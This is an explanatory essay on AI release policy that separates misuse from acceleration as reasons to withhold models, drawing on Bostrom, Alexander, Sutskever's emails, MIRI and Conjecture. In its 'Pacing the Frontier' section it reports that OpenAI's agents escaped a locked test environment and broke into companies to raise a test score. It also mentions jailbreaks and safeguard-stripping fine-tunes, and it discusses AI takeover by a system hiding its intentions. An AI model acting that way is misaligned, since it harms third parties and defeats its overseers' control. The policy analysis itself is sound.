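# Misuse and Acceleration as Reasons to Withhold AI Models: How Public Debates over Openness Confuse Them

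## Two different reasons to hold back an AI model

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can keep it private, sell access to it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have argued over how open particular models should be: GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first published only in part; the Llama models of Meta, Facebook's owner; downloadable models from Chinese laboratories; and, in 2026, Claude Fable 5, whose usefulness to rival AI developers Anthropic deliberately limited.

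People who want a developer to withhold a model or a research finding usually have one of two reasons. The misuse rationale is that someone could use it to do harm. The acceleration rationale is that releasing it would speed up AI development or help a competitor catch up, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The two rationales depend on different facts, so evidence that settles one can leave the other unresolved.

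### What a developer can release

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, a process in which a computer works through huge quantities of text or other data and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without paying for the training.

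A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and keep the rest. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides a system into the model itself, material that helps outsiders judge the model's risks (training data, test results), and material that helps them build something similar, chiefly a technical paper and the training code. A developer can also let people use a model without giving it to them. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Under open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Open weights are not strictly open source if the developer withholds the training code or attaches a restrictive licence, as Meta has with Llama.

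Some developers choose a staged release, publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model first and larger ones later, with study in between. This works only if the unpublished part doesn't leak. Solaiman records that in 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before the downloadable one, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, correct the model for every user at once, or switch it off. Nobody can do these things to a model that people run on their own machines. Running a model locally lets users keep sensitive data in-house and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) for a neglected language or a specialised job such as legal drafting. But fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical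 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A developer also cannot take back a release. Download sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will probably find one elsewhere.

Hosted access is less secure than this contrast suggests. Users of hosted models also find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. And a competitor can question a hosted model at length and train its own weaker model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Competitors can therefore gain some of a model's abilities even if the company that built it keeps the weights secret.

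### What has to happen for each fear to come true

A release leads to misuse only if somebody who wants to do harm gets hold of the model, the model adds to what that person could already do, and existing defences are too weak to stop the attempt. For example, a fraudster might want to imitate the voice of a victim's relative on the telephone. A new voice model adds little if an existing program does this just as well, and the fraud may fail anyway if the bank phones back before it moves any money.

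Most of the argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, a write-up of her law class, gives a typical exchange. People who favour restriction cite a study in which MIT students used AI to design potential bioweapons within an hour; Daniel Ho of Stanford replies that the students found information that was already on Wikipedia. If Ho is right, the study is weak evidence for withholding anything. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one over successive releases. Publication may also help people defend against attacks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that the net effect depends on factors such as the cost of protection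 and the number of people who could reproduce the research themselves.

A release can do harm through acceleration even if everyone involved means well. For this to happen, the release has to give developers something they can use, such as a method, a model to build on, or just proof that a thing is possible and that customers want it. At least one developer has to move faster as a result, and the faster pace has to make matters worse, usually by leaving less time to make powerful systems safe.

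*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) suggests three examples of acceleration. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 probably hastened the spread of similar models, through publicity and what it revealed about algorithms. A paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models, because it described a better way to spend a training budget. ChatGPT seems to have increased both the pace of AI development and the excitement about it. These claims are judgements rather than measurements. None of the three examples involved open weights, since OpenAI hosted GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the Chinchilla example is a paper. If acceleration is a sound reason for holding back, it applies to many decisions besides whether to publish weights.

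### Three forms of acceleration

Overall speed-up is the form of the acceleration rationale in which the whole field reaches powerful AI sooner. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that safety research is already fairly open, so further openness helps other AI work more than safety work and leaves the world less time to prepare. He treated this as one effect among several. He expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest influence on the speed of development, and earlier AI would also bring its benefits sooner to people now alive.

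In catch-up, a particular rival narrows the leader's advantage. The field as a whole need not move any faster, since the rival may only be copying what the leader already has. Bostrom thought this kind of effect mattered more. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and a leader with a small lead risks losing it by stopping. He imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay first, but one with a month's lead cannot. Other people care about a lead because of who holds it, as in the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) presents that dispute as a debate over whether American secrecy protects the country's lead or helps China catch up.

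Race pressure is the form of acceleration in which a release pushes competitors to move faster and take less care. It does not require any transfer of knowledge, because an impressive demonstration may be enough to frighten a rival into hurrying. In the journal version of *Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom gave as a central concern that competitors trying to be first may accept higher levels of existential risk. Wasil and colleagues imagine a scenario in which some 20 major laboratories are all within three months of the leader and even cautious ones feel obliged to cut back on safety, which lowers the general standard and increases the pressure again. The same reasoning can also support continuing development. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and so has an interest in continuing, uses it in its 2026 safety policy to defend dropping an earlier commitment to limit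 risk regardless of what others did. It claims that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

A release can produce one of these effects without the others. A method that every laboratory adopts at once speeds up the field but leaves the gaps between laboratories roughly unchanged. A stolen copy of the leader's model lets one rival catch up without advancing the frontier, the most capable AI models at a given time.

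Some cases involve both misuse and acceleration. Wasil and colleagues discuss, under misuse, the possibility that published research helps an authoritarian government develop powerful AI, which it then turns on its enemies. Here a developer catches up and also means harm. Two questions help to sort such cases. Would the worry remain if everyone who received the release were well-meaning? Would it remain if no developer moved any faster? For the authoritarian government the answer to both is probably no, so treating the case as both misuse and acceleration is not a confusion.

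### The two vary independently

The table gives four invented releases, each high or low on the two scales.

| | High acceleration | Low acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| **High misuse** | Weights and training code of a model well ahead of all others and expert at breaking into computers | A collection of prompts that defeat the refusals of popular models |
| **Low misuse** | A method that halves the cost of training a model of any given ability | Weights of a small translation model for a minority language, years behind the frontier |

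A cheaper way to train models is immediately useful to every laboratory but not to a fraudster. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* mentions that researchers might discover such a method by accident while trying to make AI safer, so the intentions behind a finding don't settle which concern applies. The collection of prompts, by contrast, gives an ill-meaning person immediate help but teaches a laboratory almost nothing about building a better model. Bostrom drew a similar line between the code for autonomous weapons, which he had not heard anyone propose to publish, and basic research, which yields techniques for many purposes.

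"Low" in the table does not mean zero, and the table describes only the near future, because after some years cheaper training will bring capable models within reach of people who want to do harm. Real disputes also mostly concern releases in the top left corner, new models of unusual ability, where a person can hold both fears at once and rarely has to say which matters more. Such releases are not rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only several months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an estimate of about a year.

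Developers can act on concerns about misuse and acceleration separately, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company's safeguards sent requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and notified the user, while different measures made Fable 5 less useful for building frontier AI.

### Reasons that are neither

Some people object to losing control over a released model, whatever happens next. Developers who build on open weights inherit the model's flaws, and its maker cannot force them to install a correction. A clinic could go on getting wrong answers from an outdated copy with no criminal and no race anywhere in the story. Wasil and colleagues point to the asymmetry behind this: a developer that holds back can always publish later, and one that publishes cannot reverse it. That is a reason for caution under any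 worry. (In AI safety writing "loss of control" more often refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, which is a different matter.)

The worry about concentration of power mostly favours release. Solaiman calls it one of the most prominent arguments for giving people access, since otherwise a few rich companies decide how AI develops. But Bostrom reasoned that once algorithms are available to everyone, influence depends more on who can afford the computers, so someone who dislikes the existing distribution of wealth might hesitate to publish them.

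Commercial interest is the oldest reason for secrecy. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how criminals and states might abuse AI, observed that researchers who withheld results at that time usually did so to protect intellectual property. Openness also serves commercial interests. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that the chipmaker Nvidia gains from a world of many small builders. It also notes that the remedies Anthropic prefers favour companies that already own the computing power.

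To set a precedent for caution before a model requires it, a developer may also withhold a model it considers fairly harmless. One question about GPT-2 in 2019 was whether the concern was about that model or future ones.

### Four ways to confuse them

The words "dangerous", "safety" and "national security" can each refer to both misuse and acceleration. If a minister calls a model too dangerous to publish, half her audience may think of poisoners while the other half thinks of a foreign laboratory using it to catch up. Farahany gave her students a brief for restricting open weights that comes close to this, listing novel bioweapons and strategic advantages for foreign adversaries as points in a single case. Evidence of confusion would be a speaker who never explains how the harm would come about, or who gives both explanations under one label, and an audience whose members then respond to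 different claims. A vague headline is weak evidence if the speaker explains the mechanism elsewhere.

The stated reason may differ from the operative one, the reason that actually drove the decision. Suppose a company tells the press that it is protecting the public from fraudsters, while its board minutes cover only how long a competitor would need to copy the model. A claim that the two reasons differ should require strong evidence, because a company that profits from secrecy may still sincerely believe its stated reason. In the case of Claude Fable 5, Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes a passage in which Anthropic mentions both its worry about acceleration and the fact that its terms of service already forbid using the model to develop competing ones. The restriction serves both purposes, but the passage does not show which counted for more.

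A document from the time in which the people responsible gave a different reason among themselves than they gave in public would count as evidence. One such document is an internal OpenAI email by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which Willison (2024) reproduced. Sutskever wrote that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware to build unsafe AI, but that sharing was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". At least in this email, he gave a commercial reason for openness and a safety reason for later secrecy. The email does not establish what decided any particular release years later.

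A mismatched reply refutes one reason for withholding a model when the other was at issue. For example, an official might object that a new training method would help rival laboratories, and a researcher might answer that criminals have no use for it. Showing a mismatch requires both the objection and the reply, to check whether the objection would still stand if the reply were true. It is not a mistake if the researcher was answering someone else who had raised the concern about criminals.

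A mismatched remedy is a measure that people defend for one reason although it could work, if at all, only for another. For example, a government alarmed by fraud at home might ban the sale of advanced chips to a rival country, while the fraudsters keep using a model they downloaded last year. A mismatch can be identified by comparing the purpose supporters give for a measure with the step in the chain of events that it would interrupt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may hinder a criminal, but it does nothing about a competitor who reads the technical paper. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) holds that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A remedy that works poorly is not necessarily mismatched, because the term applies only if the measure would miss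 its stated purpose even when everyone obeyed it.

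## The arguments for holding back, in their holders' words

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that hosts its model may discover that a customer is using it to plan a break-in at a hospital's computer network, but it will probably never hear of someone doing the same with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

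The misuse argument is strongest when it is limited to a few very capable models, since misuse matters much less if a model can't do serious damage. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues limited it this way in their 2023 paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI up to then. But they argued that some models likely to appear in the near future might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those models, at least at first. They also counted faster progress among the advantages of openness, whereas someone who wants to withhold models to avoid accelerating AI would count it as a disadvantage.

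Because a release is permanent, the publisher also has to guess what people will do with the model years later, when they have better software to connect it to and cheaper ways to train it further. A safety test on release day cannot settle that, and neither can the model's refusals if anyone can retrain it to comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to publish that model's weights. He passed on an anecdotal report that Kimi K3 had no biology safeguards, but thought relying on such safeguards would be foolish anyway, since after publication "the worst person in the world would remove them". He also quoted a security tester who found the model disappointing at finding software flaws, so his post gives little indication of how much harm this particular model could do.

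Timing may favour the attacker as well. An attacker with a model that finds security holes can start work the day he downloads it, but a hospital has to wait for a supplier to write a patch and then install it on every machine. A company that hosts its model can give defenders access a few months before anyone else, whereas publishing the weights gives both sides the model on the same day.

Bostrom described an extreme version of this problem in his paper on openness. He imagined biotechnology so advanced that engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, he expected the organism to get out eventually, through an accident, blackmail, war, or someone with apocalyptic values. The chance of avoiding this falls as the number of groups rises. He had in mind far more advanced technology than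 today's, but the reasoning applies to any tool for which attack is much cheaper than defence.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The acceleration case has a longer written history, much of which begins with a blog post. In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything it developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably contain the occasional bad actor better than one very powerful AI would.

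A few days later, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected to both the question and the answer. He said that he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if a villain managed to use the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), because he doubted that anybody would be able to control it at all. He proposed a different pair of characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he will test his system for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips years of testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it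 on while Dr. Good is still testing.

Alexander illustrated this with an invented history of the atomic bomb. Some well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the weapon, so they find a design that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household in the world. But a bomb built slightly wrong explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. Within a week both hemispheres are gone, even if nobody intended it.

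The essay is therefore mainly about catch-up, though the rival is a careless developer rather than a foreign one, as in later disputes. It is also partly about overall speed-up, because Alexander thought openness would let the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI research. Race pressure appears only at the end, as a cause of openness. Conversations with people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up too fast for any careful team to keep pace, and he wondered whether OpenAI's plan was an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who needed help.

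His argument has two premises. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to well above it in a very short time. He thought this plausible partly because evolution took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands of years to get from there to nuclear weapons. The second is that such a system is hard to control. He agreed that if progress is slow and control is easy, then who owns the AI is the right thing to worry about, and OpenAI's plan makes sense. But he thought the plan's benefit was too small for its risk, because a company monopolising AI, or rich people having better AI than everyone else, seemed to him minor problems next to human extinction.

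Alexander also had a misuse reason for secrecy, but it applied to only one of several scenarios he considered possible. In that scenario, an AI could outgrow the American military before the government noticed, yet would still obey its owner. He wrote that we really would have to worry about Dr. Evil in that case and should not give him our research.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, and that the public should oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. He summarised the objection to open source as the fear that it will instruct "people with bad or careless intention", although Alexander had written almost entirely about the careless. The summary doesn't distinguish the two worries, but the reply addresses both, because neither a malicious nor a careless person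 can build the dangerous system without enormous computers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people concerned about AI safety also disagreed among themselves about openness, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create general AI in a few hands.

### The unscrupulous builder

On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his OpenAI colleagues, and 48 minutes later Ilya Sutskever replied with the email on becoming less open, which includes the remark about recruitment. The GitHub user sdan (2024) transcribed the exchange from emails that OpenAI had attached to a public statement. Read in order, the emails show that Sutskever was summarising Alexander's argument and largely accepting it. He made his warning about an unscrupulous builder with plenty of hardware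 conditional on a hard takeoff occurring and on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. Both conditions come from the essay.

Sutskever's email belongs with the acceleration rationale, in its catch-up form, although "unscrupulous" sounds like the language of misuse. The harm he described comes from an unsafe AI that rapidly becomes more powerful, not from what its builder wants to do with it. A well-meaning but impatient team with the same hardware would produce the same result, since Sutskever assumes that an unsafe system is easier to build than a safe one. The worry would disappear if the published work didn't help anyone build faster. In this context, "unscrupulous" most naturally means willing to cut corners, like Dr. Amoral. It could also cover a builder with bad aims, a reading Sutskever had no reason to exclude when writing to three colleagues about an essay.

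OpenAI (2024) published the email in March to rebut a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. The main text quotes the sentences about becoming less open and not sharing the science, followed by Musk's reply, "Yup". It omits the opening sentence about the hard takeoff and ends the quotation just before the clause about recruitment, though both are in the attached email. OpenAI was a party to a legal dispute and was selecting evidence to show that Musk had agreed. But a reader of the main text alone would not learn of the fear that prompted the email or the commercial reason for staying open in the meantime.

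Another attached email gives a reason for secrecy that does not involve danger. In January 2018 a correspondent, whose name OpenAI masked, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. The correspondent added that continuing to publish might make things worse by helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the email and commented that it was exactly right. In this argument, openness would widen the lead of a rival that is already ahead. The correspondent did not accuse Google of recklessness or bad intentions, but plainly thought it mattered who won.

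### Why a close race is dangerous

Alexander's doctors differ in character, but Bostrom argued that a close race can make even careful developers behave like Dr. Amoral. Besides pausing, he considered safety measures that make a system less effective. Suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept this temporarily while improving the safe version or negotiating an agreement with others, but one whose competitors are just behind would lose first place. Openness also increases the number of competitors near the front. With enough of them, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a larger group is harder to bring to an agreement. Shared code might make matters worse, because systems built from it would tend to share its flaws.

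*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay that cites both Alexander and Bostrom, applies this reasoning to OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI made DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, more dangerous simply by becoming a credible close competitor, which gave DeepMind a reason to hurry. It adds that OpenAI's publishing then made it easier for further competitors to appear, some of them perhaps less committed to safety. The first effect is race pressure, which would have occurred even if OpenAI had published nothing, and the second is catch-up.

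Bostrom was less certain about speed. Earlier AI would leave less time to prepare, but it might also arrive in time to prevent another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He also raised an objection to holding back too soon. If very advanced AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it would not make the race closer. A laboratory could therefore be open at first and close later, as Sutskever had proposed to Musk. But Bostrom noted that one of the main attractions of openness is its promise of a share in the eventual benefits for everyone, and a laboratory that keeps the option of closing hasn't really made that promise.

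The one exception to his doubts was publishing techniques for making AI safe, which seemed to him unambiguously good provided that it did not reveal too much else.

### Laboratories that kept their own research secret

That condition is difficult to meet, and in November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, stopped assuming it could do so. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

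MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Much of this work tried to replace confused ideas with precise ones, and Soares did not know what else the precise ideas might make possible. He gave two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes computations more trustworthy but not faster. If MIRI's results were like that, he argued, the institute should distribute them as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to discovering the methods used in programs that recognise cats, even though you can build such a program without thinking much about the theory. If a theory of alignment were like probability theory, publishing it might open up new ways of making AI more capable. Since it may take years to find out where an idea leads, Soares argued for delay, potentially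 a very long one.

The worry here is that safety research, rather than a product or a model, will speed up AI development overall. Soares gave five reasons for MIRI's policy in his short summary. Only two involve the risk of advancing AI capabilities, and none concerns a malicious reader. The other three are that the institute was in a hurry, that half-finished thoughts would not be of much use to outsiders, and that explaining them takes time away from research. He also reported that MIRI's researchers had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and that they thought more freely in meetings where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. An objection about acceleration would therefore have addressed only part of MIRI's case.

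Outsiders would find it hard to judge how much the policy achieved, because the evidence would be the unpublished research. The reports of freer thinking come from MIRI's own staff. Soares conceded that the fear of helping capabilities research would matter less if general AI was already close, since MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence it, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cautiously welcomed the policy. OpenAI had already predicted in its own charter that it would publish less. Clark thought MIRI's step useful if only because it would generate information about its consequences.

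Conjecture, a company founded to work on alignment, wrote more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy begins by noting that "infohazard" can mean information that harms the person who hears it, or information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or "falls into the wrong hands". Conjecture chose a narrower meaning, information that speeds the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. All its examples concern faster ways to train neural networks, including leaks of the code and of theories that lead to new techniques. Staff may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in a technique someone else has published, because that might draw attention to it.

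The last example shows how this differs from a misuse policy. A laboratory that fears criminals can check who is asking and share with people it trusts not to commit crimes. Conjecture allowed sharing with named people and groups on the basis that they would keep the secret, since each additional person might spread it. It calculated that if each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability p, all of them do so with probability p to the power of 30. This is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95%, and 4% if p is 90%. So Conjecture told staff no more than they needed to know, and threatened to dismiss anyone, including senior managers, who leaked on purpose.

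Conjecture was mostly concerned with speeding up AI progress overall, although it also worried about handing capabilities to groups "without restraint" and described other organisations as racing towards AGI. It acknowledged a drawback of withholding ideas, estimating that 99% of them are not solutions and are valuable only for prompting other people's thinking, so they are worth nothing unless shared. Safety researchers who accept its policy slow down their own field as well as the capabilities research they are worried about.

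Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains a looser version of the same principle. The company said that it generally does not publish its work on making models more capable, because it does not want to increase the rate of progress. A commenter in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* quoted a fuller explanation from Anthropic, which said that it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against its "capabilities/acceleratory risk", and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. The concern here too is overall speed-up. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since a company that sells access to AI models would want to keep its best methods from competitors in any case.

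### "Pacing the Frontier"

Most of these documents came from small groups deciding what to do with their own work. In July 2026 the acceleration case became a request to governments, with far more people behind it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

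A week later employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence; Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

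The letter's signatories wanted help building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause or ask anyone to withhold a model. The letter discusses both the overall speed-up from AI systems that do AI research and the race pressure that makes the companies feel unable to slow down alone.

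The Axios headline compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than nobody. But a company loses its position and achieves little if it stops while the others continue, and it can take the lead if it continues while the others stop, so they all continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander guessed that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would mostly go to the others. He thought development might even speed up as a result. His guesses agree with the justification Anthropic gives for not pausing alone.

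In the same post Alexander quoted Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI publication Transformer, who distinguished two versions of the problem. The American government could solve the one between American companies by regulating them all, but the one between America and China is harder because each country would suspect the other of cheating. Hashim read the letter as a call for work on a treaty, for talks with China, and for technology that would let each side check that the other was complying, though he said he did not know what the signatories themselves had in mind. Soares, by then MIRI's president, thought the letter too little and too late.

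Altman had not signed when Alexander wrote, although OpenAI endorsed the letter. In a podcast interview quoted by Axios, he said that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". This is a reason to go slower, but society would largely be hardening against attacks, whether a criminal directs them or, as at Hugging Face, an AI system carries them out without anyone's instruction. In this argument, rapid progress is dangerous because defences take time to build, which connects acceleration to misuse. To answer it, someone would have to show that defenders can keep up, rather than just that progress is good for the economy.

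OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Both are at or near the front of the field, so they would also benefit commercially from an agreement that held everyone to a common pace, but that does not show that their staff signed for this reason. Someone can consistently want both a slower frontier and open weights. Willison describes another open letter, published four days earlier, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models. OpenAI also added its name to that letter, but Anthropic did not, and Amodei replied with a post that raised both misuse and the progress of authoritarian governments.

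### Alexander changes his mind about openness

After the letter from the 235 companies, people wondered who was on the other side. Some supporters of open weights suspected the AI safety movement. In August 2026 Alexander, who belongs to the movement, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the suspicion was reasonable but mistaken. He said most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and he knew of none that made open weights a centrepiece of its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they presented this as collateral damage. His account is a well-connected insider's impression rather than a survey, and he said he was not fully up to date and asked readers to tell him of exceptions.

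Alexander himself was neutral, and he explained why by separating misuse by humans from a takeover by AI. This differs slightly from the distinction between misuse and acceleration, because a takeover is an outcome and acceleration is one way to reach it. But Alexander feared a system that escapes control in his 2015 writing, and Sutskever and Bostrom feared the same thing, so the essay shows what became of the older argument.

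On takeover, he reasoned that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists would not be spoiling a solution the large companies already have. If the companies do solve alignment, he estimated that the best open-weight models would still be about six months behind theirs. The aligned models could use that time to warn people and prepare, and he expected the defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

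Misuse troubled him more, since AI systems can already break into computers effectively, but he did not think it was worth a political fight now. He argued that people hate to prepare for disasters but love to react to them, and often overreact. Campaigners should therefore use their limited influence on prevention only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. An AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. Misuse by criminals would come with plenty of warning. They would use open-weight models to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, people would sue the companies that had allowed the breaches, and the government would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

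He applied the same reasoning to biological weapons, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed nobody. He argued that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expected that a poisoner who killed two people with an AI's help instead of one would be enough to bring on a ban. He admitted that the best objection is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. He thought it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, and he expected the hacking to alarm people enough in any case.

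Alexander's plan has a serious difficulty, because a ban after the first disaster would stop the next release, but criminals would keep every model they had already downloaded. The plan works only if the models already in circulation can't do much worse than that disaster. This seems plausible for hacking, because attacks are frequent and would show fairly soon what a model makes possible. It is much less clear for biology, where a model could be available for years before a competent person tried to use it. Alexander's neutrality is also partly tactical. He expects that open weights will probably not last, but believes the coalition defending them is too strong to defeat in advance and has a point about the danger of depending on a few corporations.

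He also explained why this does not contradict what he wrote in 2015. He and others who objected to OpenAI's original plan did not know how much would depend on computing power and training, and they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. On that assumption, anybody with a leaked algorithm could have become a leading laboratory. With open weights, he now says, people can use a model "but not improve upon it". Hibbard had made much the same objection within three months of the original essay, and Bostrom had left open whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck. Even Sutskever, in his email, had assumed a builder with an overwhelming amount of hardware.

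"Not improve upon it" is too strong, because people who download a model can train it further for particular jobs. But most of them lack the computing power to build the next frontier model. Alexander's change of mind therefore weakens the acceleration case against publishing weights more than the case against publishing methods, which a well-funded rival with its own computers can use at once. Alexander's new view might also need revising if AI systems come to automate AI research, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" expect. A downloaded model could then do some of the work of a research staff, though its owner would still need the computing power.

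## The arguments for open release, and which worry each answers

Alexander is neutral about open weights, but many researchers, companies and officials support them. Their most carefully developed argument is that a release often adds little to the harm people can already do.

### What a release adds

By early 2024 researchers had warned that open models could help people run scams, spread disinformation and make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how well the evidence supported these warnings. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Llama, that other developers adapt. The paper's 25 authors included Daniel Ho and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies with an interest in open models.

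They defined marginal risk as the amount by which open models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse", compared with closed models or older technology such as a search engine. Their method for assessing it has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, she looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily people could build new defences, and lists her assumptions and uncertainties.

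To show that an open model makes email scams worse, an analyst would need evidence that more scams succeed. Showing that the model can write a convincing scam email isn't enough, because criminals already send them and filters catch many of them regardless of who or what wrote the text.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in detail:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
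|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states that automate the search for weak points | People who alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Harm without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders search for flaws first, and companies reward people who report them | Platforms remove known images |
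| What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Models tuned to imitate one person, easy for non-experts to use; several real incidents |
| New defences | AI tools that find flaws and watch for attacks | Difficult, since the models run on a phone or laptop, though a crackdown on specially tuned versions is feasible |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already in circulation will go on causing harm |

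They judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second, so the method doesn't always favour release. The software case also shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into real companies during a test, so the 2024 judgement is unreliable until somebody repeats the analysis.

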